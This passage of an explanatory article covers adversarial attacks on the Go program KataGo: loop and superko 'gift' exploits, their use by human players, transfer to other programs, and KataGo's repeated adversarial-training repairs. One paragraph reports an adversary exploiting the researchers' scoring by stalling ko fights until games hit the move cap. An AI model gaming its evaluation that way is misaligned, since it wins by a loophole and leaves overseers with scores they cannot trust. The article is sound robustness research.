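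The Elo formula gives a rough measure of how much the extra search helps. The adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits corresponds to a lead of about 620 points, and its 72% win rate at ten million visits to a lead of about 160. The 2,400-fold increase in visits therefore gained KataGo about 460 points against the adversary. Wang and colleagues estimate that an older KataGo network gains 834 points against ordinary opponents from only a fiftyfold increase, from 1,600 to 80,000 visits. The comparison is inexact, partly because the ten-million-visit games ran 1,024 search threads in parallel, which makes each visit somewhat less effective. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that extra inference compute adds little robustness.

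Some of KataGo's improvement also came from the adversary's mistakes. The adversary predicted KataGo's replies by sampling from the policy network, which underestimates a victim that searches. In five of its nine losses to KataGo with a million visits, the adversary had reached a winning position and then let the loop escape. The researchers replayed those five positions with the recursive variant of the adversary's search. The adversary found the right move in two of them when it simulated 10 visits for KataGo, and in all five when it simulated 100,000. If it had won those five games, its record would have been 46 wins in 50.

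Giving the adversary more visits does not have this effect. Against the patched network at 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with 128 to 600 of its own, and more may have hurt. Wang and colleagues infer that its strategy does not benefit from looking further ahead. This is probably because the extra visits explore more lines but still rely on the same inaccurate predictions of KataGo's replies.

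### A beginner-level player that beats KataGo

The adversary had learned something more specific than how to play strangely. Wang and colleagues tested whether strange play alone could beat the patched network, using the two random-move scripts that had beaten some unpatched networks, a script that filled the board in a spiral from the edge inwards, and a script that mirrored KataGo's moves across a diagonal. None of them worked, even when KataGo played without search, though mirroring won very occasionally. But none of the scripts was designed to build loops, so their failure doesn't show that the exploit is too complicated for a simple program.

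The adversary has little general skill at Go. Tony Wang, the novice who had beaten the passing adversary, also beat this one, by 65.5 points as White and by 36.5 as Black, according to FAR AI. The team then put the adversary on the KGS server for a month, where anyone could play it. After more than 2,300 games its rank was about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. (Kyu grades count down to 1 as players improve, and the dan grades follow.)

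This is the non-transitivity the researchers were looking for. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats every human, and a human novice beats the adversary. Ratings cannot represent this pattern. KataGo with 512 visits already has an estimated rating of 4500, so the adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo with 4,096 visits would put it above 5100, more than 1,200 points higher than the best human on record.

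The adversary used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves, as the passing adversary had against Wang. The researchers again doubt that this made much difference, since the attack transfers poorly even between some versions of KataGo.

The adversary's play is also full of errors that KataGo fails to punish. The team's expert examined ten games that the adversary had lost to KataGo at 1,600 visits. In every game, the adversary had built a loop or was one stone short of one. In four, it could have captured the loop immediately or on its next turn but let the loop escape. In the other six, KataGo broke the encirclement, but usually with moves that also made sense for finishing a game it was winning easily. These wins are therefore weak evidence that KataGo had recognised the threat.

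An experienced Go player who commented on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* wrote that the adversary often throws away a winning position several times before it wins. The commenter's explanation is that the adversary trained against a victim that rarely takes advantage of these blunders, so it never learned to avoid them.

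## People using the exploit by hand, and the other programs it beats

Kellin Pelrine, a strong player and the team's Go expert, learned the method by studying the adversary's game records and used it to beat KataGo himself. According to FAR AI, no program helped him during the games. Unlike the adversary, he could not query KataGo's network before every move.

### Pelrine's games

Pelrine's main opponent was JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo that people unconnected with the research ran on the KGS server. It was ranked 9 dan and was the strongest bot on the server at the time. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. In the one he lost, he captured the loop as planned, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win anyway. With only 15 games, the 95% confidence interval for his win rate runs from about 68% to nearly 100%.

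Wang and colleagues report that Pelrine also gave the same bot three, five and nine handicap stones and won every time. FAR AI notes that a top human player with nine extra stones would beat practically any opponent, human or program.

He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another open-source program, when each used 100,000 visits per move, far more than KataGo needs to be superhuman. Wu had trained this KataGo network for a tournament, and it was newer than the 2022 network and probably at least as strong. The team published one win over each program at this setting, so these games don't give a win rate. Pelrine also won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits per move.

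### How a person carries out the attack

*There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong post from February 2023, gives practical instructions for the method. The player's inner group needs only just enough room to live, and the outer ring needs no eyes because it only has to stop the program's stones from breaking out. The player should then fill the loop's liberties, even if an ordinary count suggests that the program will win the race. The program usually plays elsewhere, often choosing the slack moves that Go programs make when they are far ahead.

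Pelrine relied heavily on this. In his win over Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, he passed up a safe connection at move 95 to pursue the encirclement, which he completed by move 156. Leela Zero could still have saved the loop by capturing one of the groups around it, but it didn't. It lost the loop and resigned at move 199.

The game with nine handicap stones was harder to set up because the bot's stones surrounded Pelrine's inner group from the start. He had closed his ring by move 141, but it was full of defects. The bot could easily have made its group safe or captured important stones, but it did neither. The bot resigned at move 227.

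The attacker also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game, as the single loss to JBXKata005 shows. All this takes skill, and the post warns readers that they probably couldn't do it themselves.

### How strong Pelrine is

The Financial Times first reported the story in February 2023. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* and TechSpot's *Human Go player thoroughly beats AI* both place Pelrine one level below the top amateur ranking. That fits his rank of 6 dan, since amateur grades usually stop at 7 dan. The LessWrong post compares him to an international master in chess, so he is an unusually strong amateur but not a professional.

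Headlines about a "human amateur" made the feat sound easier than it was, and other parts of the coverage could also mislead. Vice wrote that Pelrine used suggestions from another computer program, but he used them only to prepare, not during play. TechSpot reported that he won 14 of 15 games against KataGo but did not mention that the opponent was a customised version on a public server. Those games were separate from the ones played at 100,000 visits.

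Pelrine is the only human winner whose skill the researchers describe, and he plays well above beginner level. The novice on the team beat the adversary but not KataGo.

### The adversary against other programs

Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary itself against two programs it had never played, Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo with 80,000. Both programs won most games against the 2022 network at 128 visits, so both were probably superhuman at these settings.

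The researchers did not retrain or adjust the adversary for Leela Zero or ELF. Its search still used KataGo's network to model their replies, so it kept predicting moves they did not play. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF (3.5%). With so few wins, the difference could easily be due to chance.

These win rates are low, but a beginner-level player should have won no games at all. Under the Elo formula, a player who wins 3.5% of games is about 575 points weaker than the opponent. If ELF's final version is rated about 4395, as Wang and colleagues' earlier estimate suggests, the adversary would have to be rated about 3820, close to the best human on record. In the discussion of the LessWrong post, one of the paper's authors made a similar comparison, saying that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would still be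 in the world's top 250. The same author said that the adversary won its games against Leela Zero and ELF by capturing loops, which rules out the possibility that the two programs lost for some unrelated reason.

In the same discussion, Wu gave two reasons why the adversary did so much worse against other programs than against KataGo. Programs differ in style, and some may be less likely to build the loops that the attack needs. The more important reason, Wu thought, was that the adversary had trained against KataGo. Wu expected one trained against Leela Zero or ELF to beat that program consistently, but nobody in the discussion had tried this.

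Pelrine's results partly support Wu's view. He won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits and at least one game at 100,000 visits, while the adversary won about one game in sixteen at up to 40,000 visits. The settings differ and Pelrine's sample is tiny, but the gap is large, probably because Pelrine understood the general idea and could adapt it to his opponent, whereas the adversary had learned to exploit the way KataGo in particular plays.

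### Wins and misjudged positions

For other programs, the strongest evidence is a complete game in which someone starts from the normal opening position and captures a loop. Test positions, in which a loop is already on the board and the program misjudges it, are weaker evidence because a program that fails the test can still be hard to beat in practice if it rarely allows the position to arise.

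Wang and colleagues report that other people have since used the attack to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, the open-source program Sai and the Chinese program FineArt. The paper gives no scores for these wins, so it is unclear how reliable the attack is against each program.

The evidence for Golaxy, another strong Chinese program, comes from test positions. The author who commented on the LessWrong post pointed to a video on the Chinese site Bilibili in which KataGo, Golaxy and FineArt all misjudge positions with loops. At the time, the team had not confirmed these results and warned that they did not prove that anyone could beat Golaxy or FineArt from an empty board. The later report of human wins settles that question only for FineArt. Wu also tested Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo (an independent reimplementation of AlphaZero) on positions by hand and found that all three made the same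 kind of error as KataGo.

| Program | Adversary's wins | Wins by people | Misjudged test positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 973 of 1,000 at 4,096 visits | Pelrine and others | Yes |
| Leela Zero | 8 of 132 | Pelrine and others | Yes |
| ELF OpenGo | 5 of 142 | Yes, no scores given | Yes |
| FineArt | Not tested | Yes, no scores given | Yes |
| Sai | Not tested | Yes, no scores given | No report |
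| Golaxy | Not tested | No report | Yes |
| MiniGo | Not tested | No report | Yes |

These results changed at least one sceptic's mind. A commenter on the post had cited the attack's low win rate against Leela Zero as evidence of a problem with one program and not with Go programs in general, but withdrew the objection after reading the replies.

The transfer also matters for security. Pelrine needed neither Leela Zero's network nor a large collection of its games to beat it. Wang and colleagues conclude that an attacker could develop an exploit on an open-source system and use it against a closed one. FineArt comes closest to a real example, though the paper does not describe how the people who beat it prepared.

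The author in the LessWrong discussion named two earlier weaknesses that Go programs had in common. One was the ladder, a long diagonal chase that programs used to misread, and the other was the "flying dagger", a complicated corner sequence named after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting. Developers had already built countermeasures to both, and neither would win consistently against a top program. As far as the team knew, the loop exploit was the first that consistently beat programs using substantial search and didn't depend on replaying a fixed sequence of moves.

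### Shin Jin-seo's match in 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the South Korean professional ranked first in the world, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul with a two-stone handicap in his favour. He apparently played ordinary Go.

The conditions favoured Shin in other ways too. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 reported in *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) that KataGo ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards, had 20 seconds per move, and had to stop computing while Shin was thinking. Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move. Still, 20 seconds on that hardware should allow KataGo thousands of visits, well above every estimated threshold for superhuman play.

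KataGo won the first game. An unusual early move disrupted Shin's preparation so badly that, he said afterwards, he wanted to ask for a restart. He kept the game under control for a while, but a small mistake at move 90 forced him to try to kill a white group in the centre, and he failed.

Shin won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. The newspaper's account of the second game, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), values the two extra stones at about 17 points and describes his plan as protecting that lead. He opened with the flying dagger. The newspaper attributes this choice to the opening's long, fixed sequence, which fills part of the board early and leaves KataGo less room to catch up, rather than to the old weakness. In the middle of the game he thought he was losing.

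The third game was calmer. According to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 观察者网 that cites the Korean agency Yonhap, the players mostly competed for territory, and Shin had announced beforehand that he would avoid fights. He built a large area from the top of the board to the centre and protected his lead to the end. *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026), in the Korean newspaper 서울신문, also credits his territorial play and avoidance of fights.

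This is almost the reverse of the loop exploit, in which the attacker falls far behind and then recovers with one huge capture. The margins also suggest that this was not the loop exploit, since a captured loop usually decides a game by far more than 11.5 points.

Some coverage overstated what Shin had done. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (September 2026) calls him the first human to defeat KataGo, but the same magazine had reported Pelrine's 14 wins in *A human has beat an AI* more than three years earlier. The Korean reporter 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, claimed only that Shin was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, and noted the handicap.

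### Ke Jie on playing badly to win

Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, seems to have been talking about the loop exploit in a livestream in August 2026, as the details he gave closely match the work on KataGo. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), an article by the Chinese online commentator 三言财经, quotes him as saying that people can now beat the best programs by pretending to be stupid. He explained that researchers had set very weak programs against strong ones, and that people had then found they could copy the approach, even when giving the program nine stones. He called the weakness a bug and did not credit the wins to superior skill.

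Ke added that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the bug in 2017, although he had once said he would have little confidence against it even with a three-stone handicap. His claim remains speculation because AlphaGo is not available for anyone to test. It may well have had the flaw, since it belongs to the same family of programs as Leela Zero and ELF.

His description also doesn't mention that the attacker has to capture a loop of the program's stones, which is the most important part. According to the article, the human plays messy moves, the program follows along, and its position slowly wears down, but messy play alone does not beat a top program.

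### Is an exploitable program superhuman?

The title of the LessWrong post claims that there are probably no superhuman Go programs if strong amateurs can beat the best ones.

Several commenters also objected to the author's original statement that Go was no longer "solved", by which the author meant that people could no longer claim to have built an unbeatable program. They pointed out that a solved game is one whose result under perfect play is known, which has never been true of full-sized Go. The author changed the title in response, but still thought that people should stop talking about Go the way they talk about chess and talk about it more like the video game StarCraft.

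Another objection was that a machine deserved the credit, because an expensive training run had discovered the attack that a person then carried out. The post's author replied that chess players prepare with computers all the time. If a computer found a flaw in one of Magnus Carlsen's favourite openings and a player used it to beat him, the win would still belong to the player. The commenter was not fully convinced, and said that querying a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times and training a program on the answers would be rather different from ordinary preparation.

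The origin of the exploit does matter when judging how likely people are to find such a flaw unaided. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before their work. But once it had been found, Pelrine and others could use it without any of the computing used to find it.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from two meanings of "superhuman". Wang and colleagues use the word for a program whose estimated rating is far above any person's, while in the post it means a program that people cannot beat. KataGo in early 2023 was superhuman only in the first sense. Ratings are unreliable here, as they were for the adversary. Pelrine's 14–1 record would put him about 460 Elo points above a bot that outranked him by three dan grades.

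Shin's match bears on the first meaning because it suggests that KataGo's lead over the best human is smaller than many had thought. It does not show that any human could match KataGo on equal terms, since Shin needed two extra stones and still lost a game. According to 观察者网, observers said before the match that even one win for Shin would be a success, because KataGo had dominated earlier games against professionals with the same handicap.

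## KataGo's repair: training on example positions

In mid-December 2022, David Wu changed KataGo's training so that about one self-play game in 1,250 began with a loop already on the board. This is a form of adversarial training, in which a system learns to resist attacks by training on them or on positions taken from them. Over the next year and a half, KataGo learned to beat the adversaries whose games had supplied the examples, but each time researchers then trained a new adversary that beat it.

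### Starting games with a loop on the board

In a seeded game, KataGo plays both sides from a position Wu has chosen, and the network learns from the game as it would from any other. Wu had already used this technique to teach KataGo the flying dagger opening. By December 2023, about 14% of self-play games started from custom positions that rarely come up in ordinary self-play, according to Tseng and colleagues.

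Wu took the loop positions from the adversary's own training and test games, then spent several hours adding contrasting versions by hand. Some gave the same group more or fewer liberties, and others varied the number of eyes that look false but are real. An eye is false if its owner will eventually have to fill it to keep the stones around it connected. In a loop, those stones may already be connected around the loop, which makes the eye real. These contrasts meant the network could not do well by treating every loop as doomed.

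These games made up about 0.08% of the total. Wang and colleagues describe the aim as improving KataGo's understanding of loops while preserving its strength in normal games. Wu was unsure so few would be enough, writing at the time that "we'll see if that tiny rate has any effect". But even 0.08% of KataGo's training data is a lot. The project generated about 266 million training samples between then and the release of the May 2023 network, so that share would be about 213,000 samples.

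The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as Wu added loops that Go players had found online, which *Beyond the Board*, FAR AI's summary of the 2024 research, also mentions. Two months into the repair, Wu reported in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo's evaluations of many of these positions had changed dramatically and were improving further with each new network. Wu concluded that vulnerable loops had been too rare in ordinary self-play for the network to learn a general method, and that a few tenths of a percent was enough to start the learning. Some kinds of loop were proving harder to learn than others.

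### The original adversary stops winning

Before the repair, the original adversary won 50 of 50 games against KataGo's newest network at 200 visits. It won 0 of 50 at 32 visits and 0 of 400 at 1,600 against the May 2023 network, which had five months of seeded training. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, reports that this network won 1,882 of 2,000 games even without search.

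These results show only that KataGo had learned to handle one fixed opponent. To test whether it had become harder to exploit in general, researchers needed an adaptive attack, one developed against the repaired system. Wang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned their adversary by training it further against the repaired networks. They began with an intermediate network at 32 visits and finished with the May 2023 network at 2,048 visits.

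After another 1,155 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 188 of 400 games (47%) against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 (17.5%) at 100,000. It still won by capturing loops, but it now built them in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. Its win rate against the unrepaired 2022 network fell from 97.3% to 55.8%. This suggests that it had found a different gap in KataGo's judgement and had not simply become better at attacking loops.

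A commenter on the LessWrong post had predicted something similar a few months earlier. The commenter argued that if the network could not recognise loops in general, it might learn to treat them as dangerous in one corner, and the adversary would then build them in another. KataGo would forget the first corner while learning the second, and the cycle would repeat indefinitely. The adversary did move its loops, but KataGo does not seem to have forgotten its earlier training, since Tseng and colleagues report that the repaired program never lost to the original adversary.

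The researchers stopped training the adversary because of a conference deadline. Its win rate was still rising, but much more slowly than it had against the unrepaired network. They estimated by eye that reaching a 90% win rate at 4,096 visits might take about 10,000 GPU-days. They also thought that with much more adversarial training of KataGo, exploiting it might take too much compute to be practical.

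### A year into the repair

By December 2023, KataGo had switched to a new network design, and the amount of data it had generated since the repair began was 3.3 times the May total. Tseng and colleagues trained the fine-tuned adversary for another 1,098 GPU-days. Over several months, they repeatedly replaced its opponent with KataGo's newest network, so they named the result the continuous adversary. It won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

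The continuous adversary also captures loops, but it builds almost the same shape inside the loop every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the repair reduced the range of positions that KataGo misjudges, so that only a narrow attack works consistently. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes a game at 65,536 visits in which the adversary completes this inner shape on move 122. KataGo has its last chance to save the loop on move 210 and loses it on move 217.

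### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary that beats the December 2023 network without capturing a loop. To encourage exploration, they started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to attack loops. After about 1,700 more GPU-days of training, the new adversary won 91% of its games against KataGo at 512 visits, well above the estimated superhuman threshold of 64. Its total training took about 6% as much compute as KataGo's.

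This adversary wins by getting KataGo to give it two stones for no reason. The trick depends on superko, the rule against recreating an earlier position. In the simplified example below, KataGo plays White and the adversary has a black group that should be dead. A, B and C are three crossings in a row.

| Move | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position before the gift | empty | White | empty |
| KataGo plays at A | White | White | empty |
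| The adversary plays at C and captures both stones | empty | empty | Black |
| KataGo would like to play at B and retake the stone | empty | White | empty |

KataGo could keep the black group dead by playing at C, which connects its stone at B to the white stones outside. Instead it plays at A, which leaves both of its stones with only one liberty, at C. The adversary plays there and captures them. The adversary's new stone has only one liberty, at B, so KataGo would normally capture it in return. But that would repeat the position in the first row of the table, as the last row shows, so superko forbids it. The adversary can then play at B and turn A into an eye. If the group already has another eye, it is now alive.

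Positional superko, which applied in these games, forbids any repetition of the board, so KataGo could not retake. Situational superko forbids a repetition only if the same player is also to move. It would have allowed KataGo to retake, because the gift, the capture and the recapture take three moves and the board would recur with the other player to move. Even then, KataGo would have gained nothing from the gift.

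KataGo could also escape by making a threat elsewhere. If the adversary answered it, the board would have changed and KataGo could retake the stone without repeating a position. The attack therefore works best when KataGo has few threats available.

In a game described on the project's website, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offers two stones on move 206, when this is still harmless, and repeats the offer several times. On move 263 the adversary makes an eye at the top of the board, after which another offer there would bring the adversary's whole group back to life. KataGo makes that offer on move 344, and the group has two eyes by move 347. KataGo still seems to be ahead, but it makes the same mistake on the left side on move 366 and loses by 10.5 points.

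Wu examined the network's raw predictions in these positions and found that they did not change with the superko rule, even though the network receives the rule as an input, along with a marker for moves the rule forbids. In the LessWrong discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu points out that the type of superko makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. Similar shapes also occur in ordinary games where a different order of moves makes the gift harmless. Wu's best guess is that the network overgeneralises from those cases.

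More search helps because the mistake is only two or three moves deep. KataGo's search soon reaches the position in which it cannot retake, and the adversary's win rate drops sharply beyond 1,024 visits. In a loop attack, by contrast, KataGo's fatal mistake can come many moves before the capture.

The adversary probably didn't win because it searched more, though it used 600 visits against KataGo's 512. Tseng and colleagues cut the gift adversary and two others to 64 visits, and all three still won between 55% and 91% of their games.

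After the researchers told Wu about the weakness that the gift adversary exploits, Wu found that older networks misjudged the same kind of position. The adversary never beat the 2022 network, even when that network used only 4 visits, but Wu thinks this is more likely because the adversary had specialised in leading the December 2023 network into such positions than because the weakness arose during the repair.

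During training, this adversary also learned to exploit the researchers' scoring. The researchers had capped games at 900 moves and scored unfinished ones as the board stood. The adversary began to prolong ko fights until games reached the limit, and at one point 59% of games ended this way. The researchers worried that it could win by stalling in positions it would lose if play continued. Counting these games as losses for the adversary cut the rate to 22%, and penalising them more than any ordinary loss cut it to zero.

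### A second repair and a bigger loop

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the continuous and gift adversaries to KataGo's training. By the May 2024 network, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits. KataGo learned to resist the continuous adversary faster than it had learned to resist the original one.

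Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary against the May 2024 network. They started from the version that Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned in 2023 and trained it for 293 more GPU-days. This "big adversary" builds a larger, oblong loop. It won 75% of its games against the network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, although it had trained against at most 1,024 visits. The researchers stopped training while it was still improving because generating games against an opponent that searches so much had come to require a lot of compute.

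| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023 | Fine-tuned in 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Fine-tuned in 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Gift | 512 | 0% |
| May 2024 | Continuous | 4,096 | 3% |
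| May 2024 | Big | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Big | 65,536 | 56% |

As the repair went on, newly trained loop adversaries won 47%, then 65%, then 75% of their games at 4,096 visits. The adversaries differed in how they trained and for how long, so the rising win rates do not show that KataGo became easier to exploit. The big adversary also won games against older networks, including 35% against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, where the continuous adversary had won 27%. Tseng and colleagues therefore doubt that the December network was harder to exploit than its successor. They suspect that the continuous adversary's long series of opponents slowed its training, and that it happened to settle on a narrow attack that was hard to improve.

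Still, these results weaken the hope that a longer repair would make attacks take too much compute. Since the repair began, the May 2024 network had trained on 4.7 times as much data as the May 2023 network, yet the new attack took only a quarter as much fine-tuning as the 2023 attack and won more often. The repair did give some protection, since no adversary has beaten a repaired network as often as the original adversary beat the 2022 network.

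Tseng and colleagues found that the repaired May 2024 network needed a larger increase in search to overcome the big adversary than to overcome a copy of itself. It therefore lacks inference-compute robustness against this attack.

KataGo's ordinary play did not get worse. At 64 visits, Tseng and colleagues rate the May 2024 network 16 points above the December 2023 one. Someone following only the ratings would have seen this slight improvement but not the remaining weakness.

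### The "0% to 92%" figure

Tseng and colleagues write in their introduction that fine-tuning raised the original adversary's win rate against the defended program from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the compute spent on the defence. These figures do not appear in the table above, and they do not say which network or how many visits the figures refer to.

The 8% figure probably refers to the big adversary and the May 2024 network. That adversary had 1,448 GPU-days of training beyond the original one, which is 7.9% of the roughly 18,412 GPU-days KataGo had used since the repair began. The same calculation gives 22% for the continuous adversary against the December 2023 network and 41% for the 2023 adversary against the May 2023 network. If this reading is right, the 92% win rate must come from a search setting below 4,096 visits, because the big adversary won 75% at 4,096, and so it is not comparable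 with win rates at that setting.

The 8% figure also understates the attack's compute relative to the repair's, because nearly all of those 18,412 GPU-days went on ordinary training. If seeded loop games took 0.3% of them, they used about 55 GPU-days, far less than the 1,448 used for the attack. Tseng and colleagues likewise conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute compared with finding it, but the defender's difficulty is that the next attack is different.

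### Which attacks a person can copy

Kellin Pelrine studied the new adversaries' games and beat the December 2023 network with versions of all three attacks, again without a program's help during play. His successes varied greatly in difficulty:

| Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gift | 1 | Several, some of which failed for lack of points |
| Continuous | 512 | More than 20 failures before a win |
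| Big | 4,096 | Won on the third attempt |

Setting up the gift attack was easy at one visit, but keeping KataGo's lead small enough for the gifts to decide the game was hard. In his win, Pelrine prepared three places where KataGo might give away stones, and it did so in two of them. At 256 and 512 visits he could still build the right shapes, but KataGo never gave away the stones. He and his co-authors think that KataGo has to search the area enough to choose the gift but not enough to find what follows. If there are valuable moves elsewhere, it plays those instead, and if there are none, it searches the gift more deeply and finds the danger. The adversary can strike this balance more precisely than a person because it can query KataGo's network before each move.

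Copying the distinctive shape inside the loop was not enough to make the continuous attack work. In several failed attempts, Pelrine built everything correctly but KataGo detected the danger in time. He finally won with a move that threatened to cut off a large tail of KataGo's stones while also filling one of the loop's liberties. The move was natural even for a player not planning to capture the loop, which may have drawn KataGo's search away from the real threat. KataGo made the same critical mistake in that position with 4,096 visits.

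The big attack was much easier for Pelrine. He built a large group inside the loop and gave his surrounding stones plenty of liberties, so that KataGo would have to detect the danger earlier to save itself. On move 142 KataGo made a seemingly unnecessary eye, perhaps because it had begun to detect a threat, but it then did not stop him from walling the loop in. He captured the loop on move 253, and KataGo resigned.

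Each attack produced one win, so these games are weak evidence of how often a person could succeed. The repair clearly made some attacks harder to carry out, since Pelrine had almost always beaten an earlier KataGo bot. But he still found one that worked within three tries against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

The repaired networks also fall short of human robustness. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur could defend against these attacks almost every time. The amateur would stop a loop attack by capturing the small group inside before the adversary captured the loop, and could stop the gift attack just by not giving away the stones.

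### Why the examples protect so narrowly

Wu attributes the repeated failures to the enormous variety of loop positions, each of which may call for different play. A loop can be large or small and can have a big eye, a small eye or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided. The loop's owner may be in a race for liberties against the stones outside it, trying to make eyes, or both. A ko can complicate any of these situations.

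Ordinary fights between groups are just as varied, but they come up constantly in self-play, so KataGo trains on many of them. Loops are rare, and what the network learns from ordinary fights does not carry over to them well enough. According to Wu, this leaves many separate flaws, some in positions that people find simple. An adversary finds one or two of these flaws more or less by chance, and its training then does little to push it towards others. Adding its games to KataGo's training data repairs the flaws it found but not the others.

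On this account, the large oblong loop was probably one of many attacks available against the May 2024 network. It also explains why each adversary looked so specialised. The continuous adversary may have made nearly identical shapes more because it happened to learn them than because KataGo had few weaknesses left. A larger and more varied set of examples might eventually cover enough cases, but nobody knows how many examples that would take.

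### KataGo's networks since 2024

The May 2024 network was the last of its design that Tseng and colleagues attacked. That month, KataGo's developers released the first in a series of larger networks, which they expected to be stronger even after allowing for its slower speed. Tseng and colleagues left it out because attacking it would have required merging a newer version of KataGo into their modified code.

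The larger design remained in use through 2025. In March 2026 a contributor known as hzy released a stronger convolutional network of similar size, trained mostly on KataGo's public data with a new optimiser. In April the project added an even larger network from hzy and the company ZhiziGo and began using it for self-play. In August the project switched self-play to a transformer, a different kind of network.

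No one appears to have published an adversary trained against any of these newer convolutional networks, so it is unknown whether they still have exploitable weaknesses with loops, or how much compute an attack would take. Their ratings still come only from games between KataGo networks, and are unlikely to reveal a flaw that only a specialised opponent exploits. More training and larger networks may have helped. But the May 2024 network also beat the continuous and gift adversaries almost every time, and 293 GPU-days of fine-tuning were enough to produce an adversary that it could not reliably beat.

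## Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's official repair depended on people noticing an attack and adding positions by hand. Tseng and colleagues also tested a defence that does this automatically. They trained a KataGo network to beat an adversary, trained the adversary to beat the improved network, and repeated the cycle nine times, hoping that eventually no new attacks would be left to find. Each network learned to beat the adversaries it had trained against, but the last network still lost to new adversaries.

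### The training procedure

1. Start with victim 0, which is the 2022 network, and adversary 0, which is the original loop adversary.
2. Train a new victim from the previous one. It plays 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Stop when its win rate against the adversary levels off.
3. Train a new adversary from the previous one, by victim-play against a frozen copy of the new victim. Stop when the adversary wins most games at a chosen number of visits, or when it has used up its compute budget.
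4. Go back to step 2.

Victim 1 trains against adversary 0, adversary 1 trains against victim 1, and so on up to adversary 9. No victim trains against adversary 9, which is used only to test victim 9.

The 18% share of games against the adversary is a compromise. In preliminary tests, the network often became much weaker at ordinary Go when self-play supplied 80% or less of its training data, and it learned to resist the adversary more slowly when self-play supplied 95% or more. Tseng and colleagues aimed for 90%. A network learns from both sides' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against an adversary, so a self-play game provides twice as much data. In every 100 games, the 82 self-play games therefore supply 164 of the 182 units of data, or about 90%. Attacks still made up a far larger share of training than in the official repair, where seeded games were at most a few tenths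 of a percent. Playing whole games against an adversary teaches the network less per game than starting from well-chosen positions, but it requires no knowledge of Go.

Ordinary playing strength fell only slightly. Victim 9 has an estimated Elo rating of 5017 at 4,096 visits, 107 points below the 2022 network but still far above any human.

The researchers applied the stopping rules flexibly. In round 1, the victim's win rate levelled off after 14 GPU-days, but they continued to 61 in the hope that it would reach 100%. The adversaries' targets changed as the rounds went on:

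| Round | Victim's training (GPU-days) | Adversary's training (GPU-days) | Most visits the adversary trained against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

Round 4 used so much compute partly because the curriculum was poor. The adversary first trained against an unfinished version of victim 4, then moved to the finished one at 64 visits and won only 3% of its games. More training against the unfinished version raised this to only 5%. Progress resumed only when the researchers started again at 4 visits, and they estimate that doing so from the start would have saved 420 GPU-days. In round 5 they gave up on reaching high search levels, and from round 6 to round 8 they mostly trained each adversary for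 a set time.

### Every adversary against every victim

Tseng and colleagues then played every adversary against every victim and arranged the win rates in a grid. This simplified version covers three rounds and gives the usual winner when the victim uses 16 visits:

| | Adversary 1 | Adversary 2 | Adversary 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Victim 1** | Adversary | Adversary | Adversary |
| **Victim 2** | Victim | Adversary | Adversary |
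| **Victim 3** | Victim | Victim | Adversary |

On the diagonal from top left to bottom right, each adversary plays the victim it trained against. Below the diagonal, victims play adversaries from earlier rounds and usually win, so they had not forgotten how to resist old attacks while learning to resist new ones. The likely reason is that KataGo trains on a large window of recent games, which here was big enough to hold the games from every earlier round. The researchers had not planned this, but it makes the procedure a little like fictitious play.

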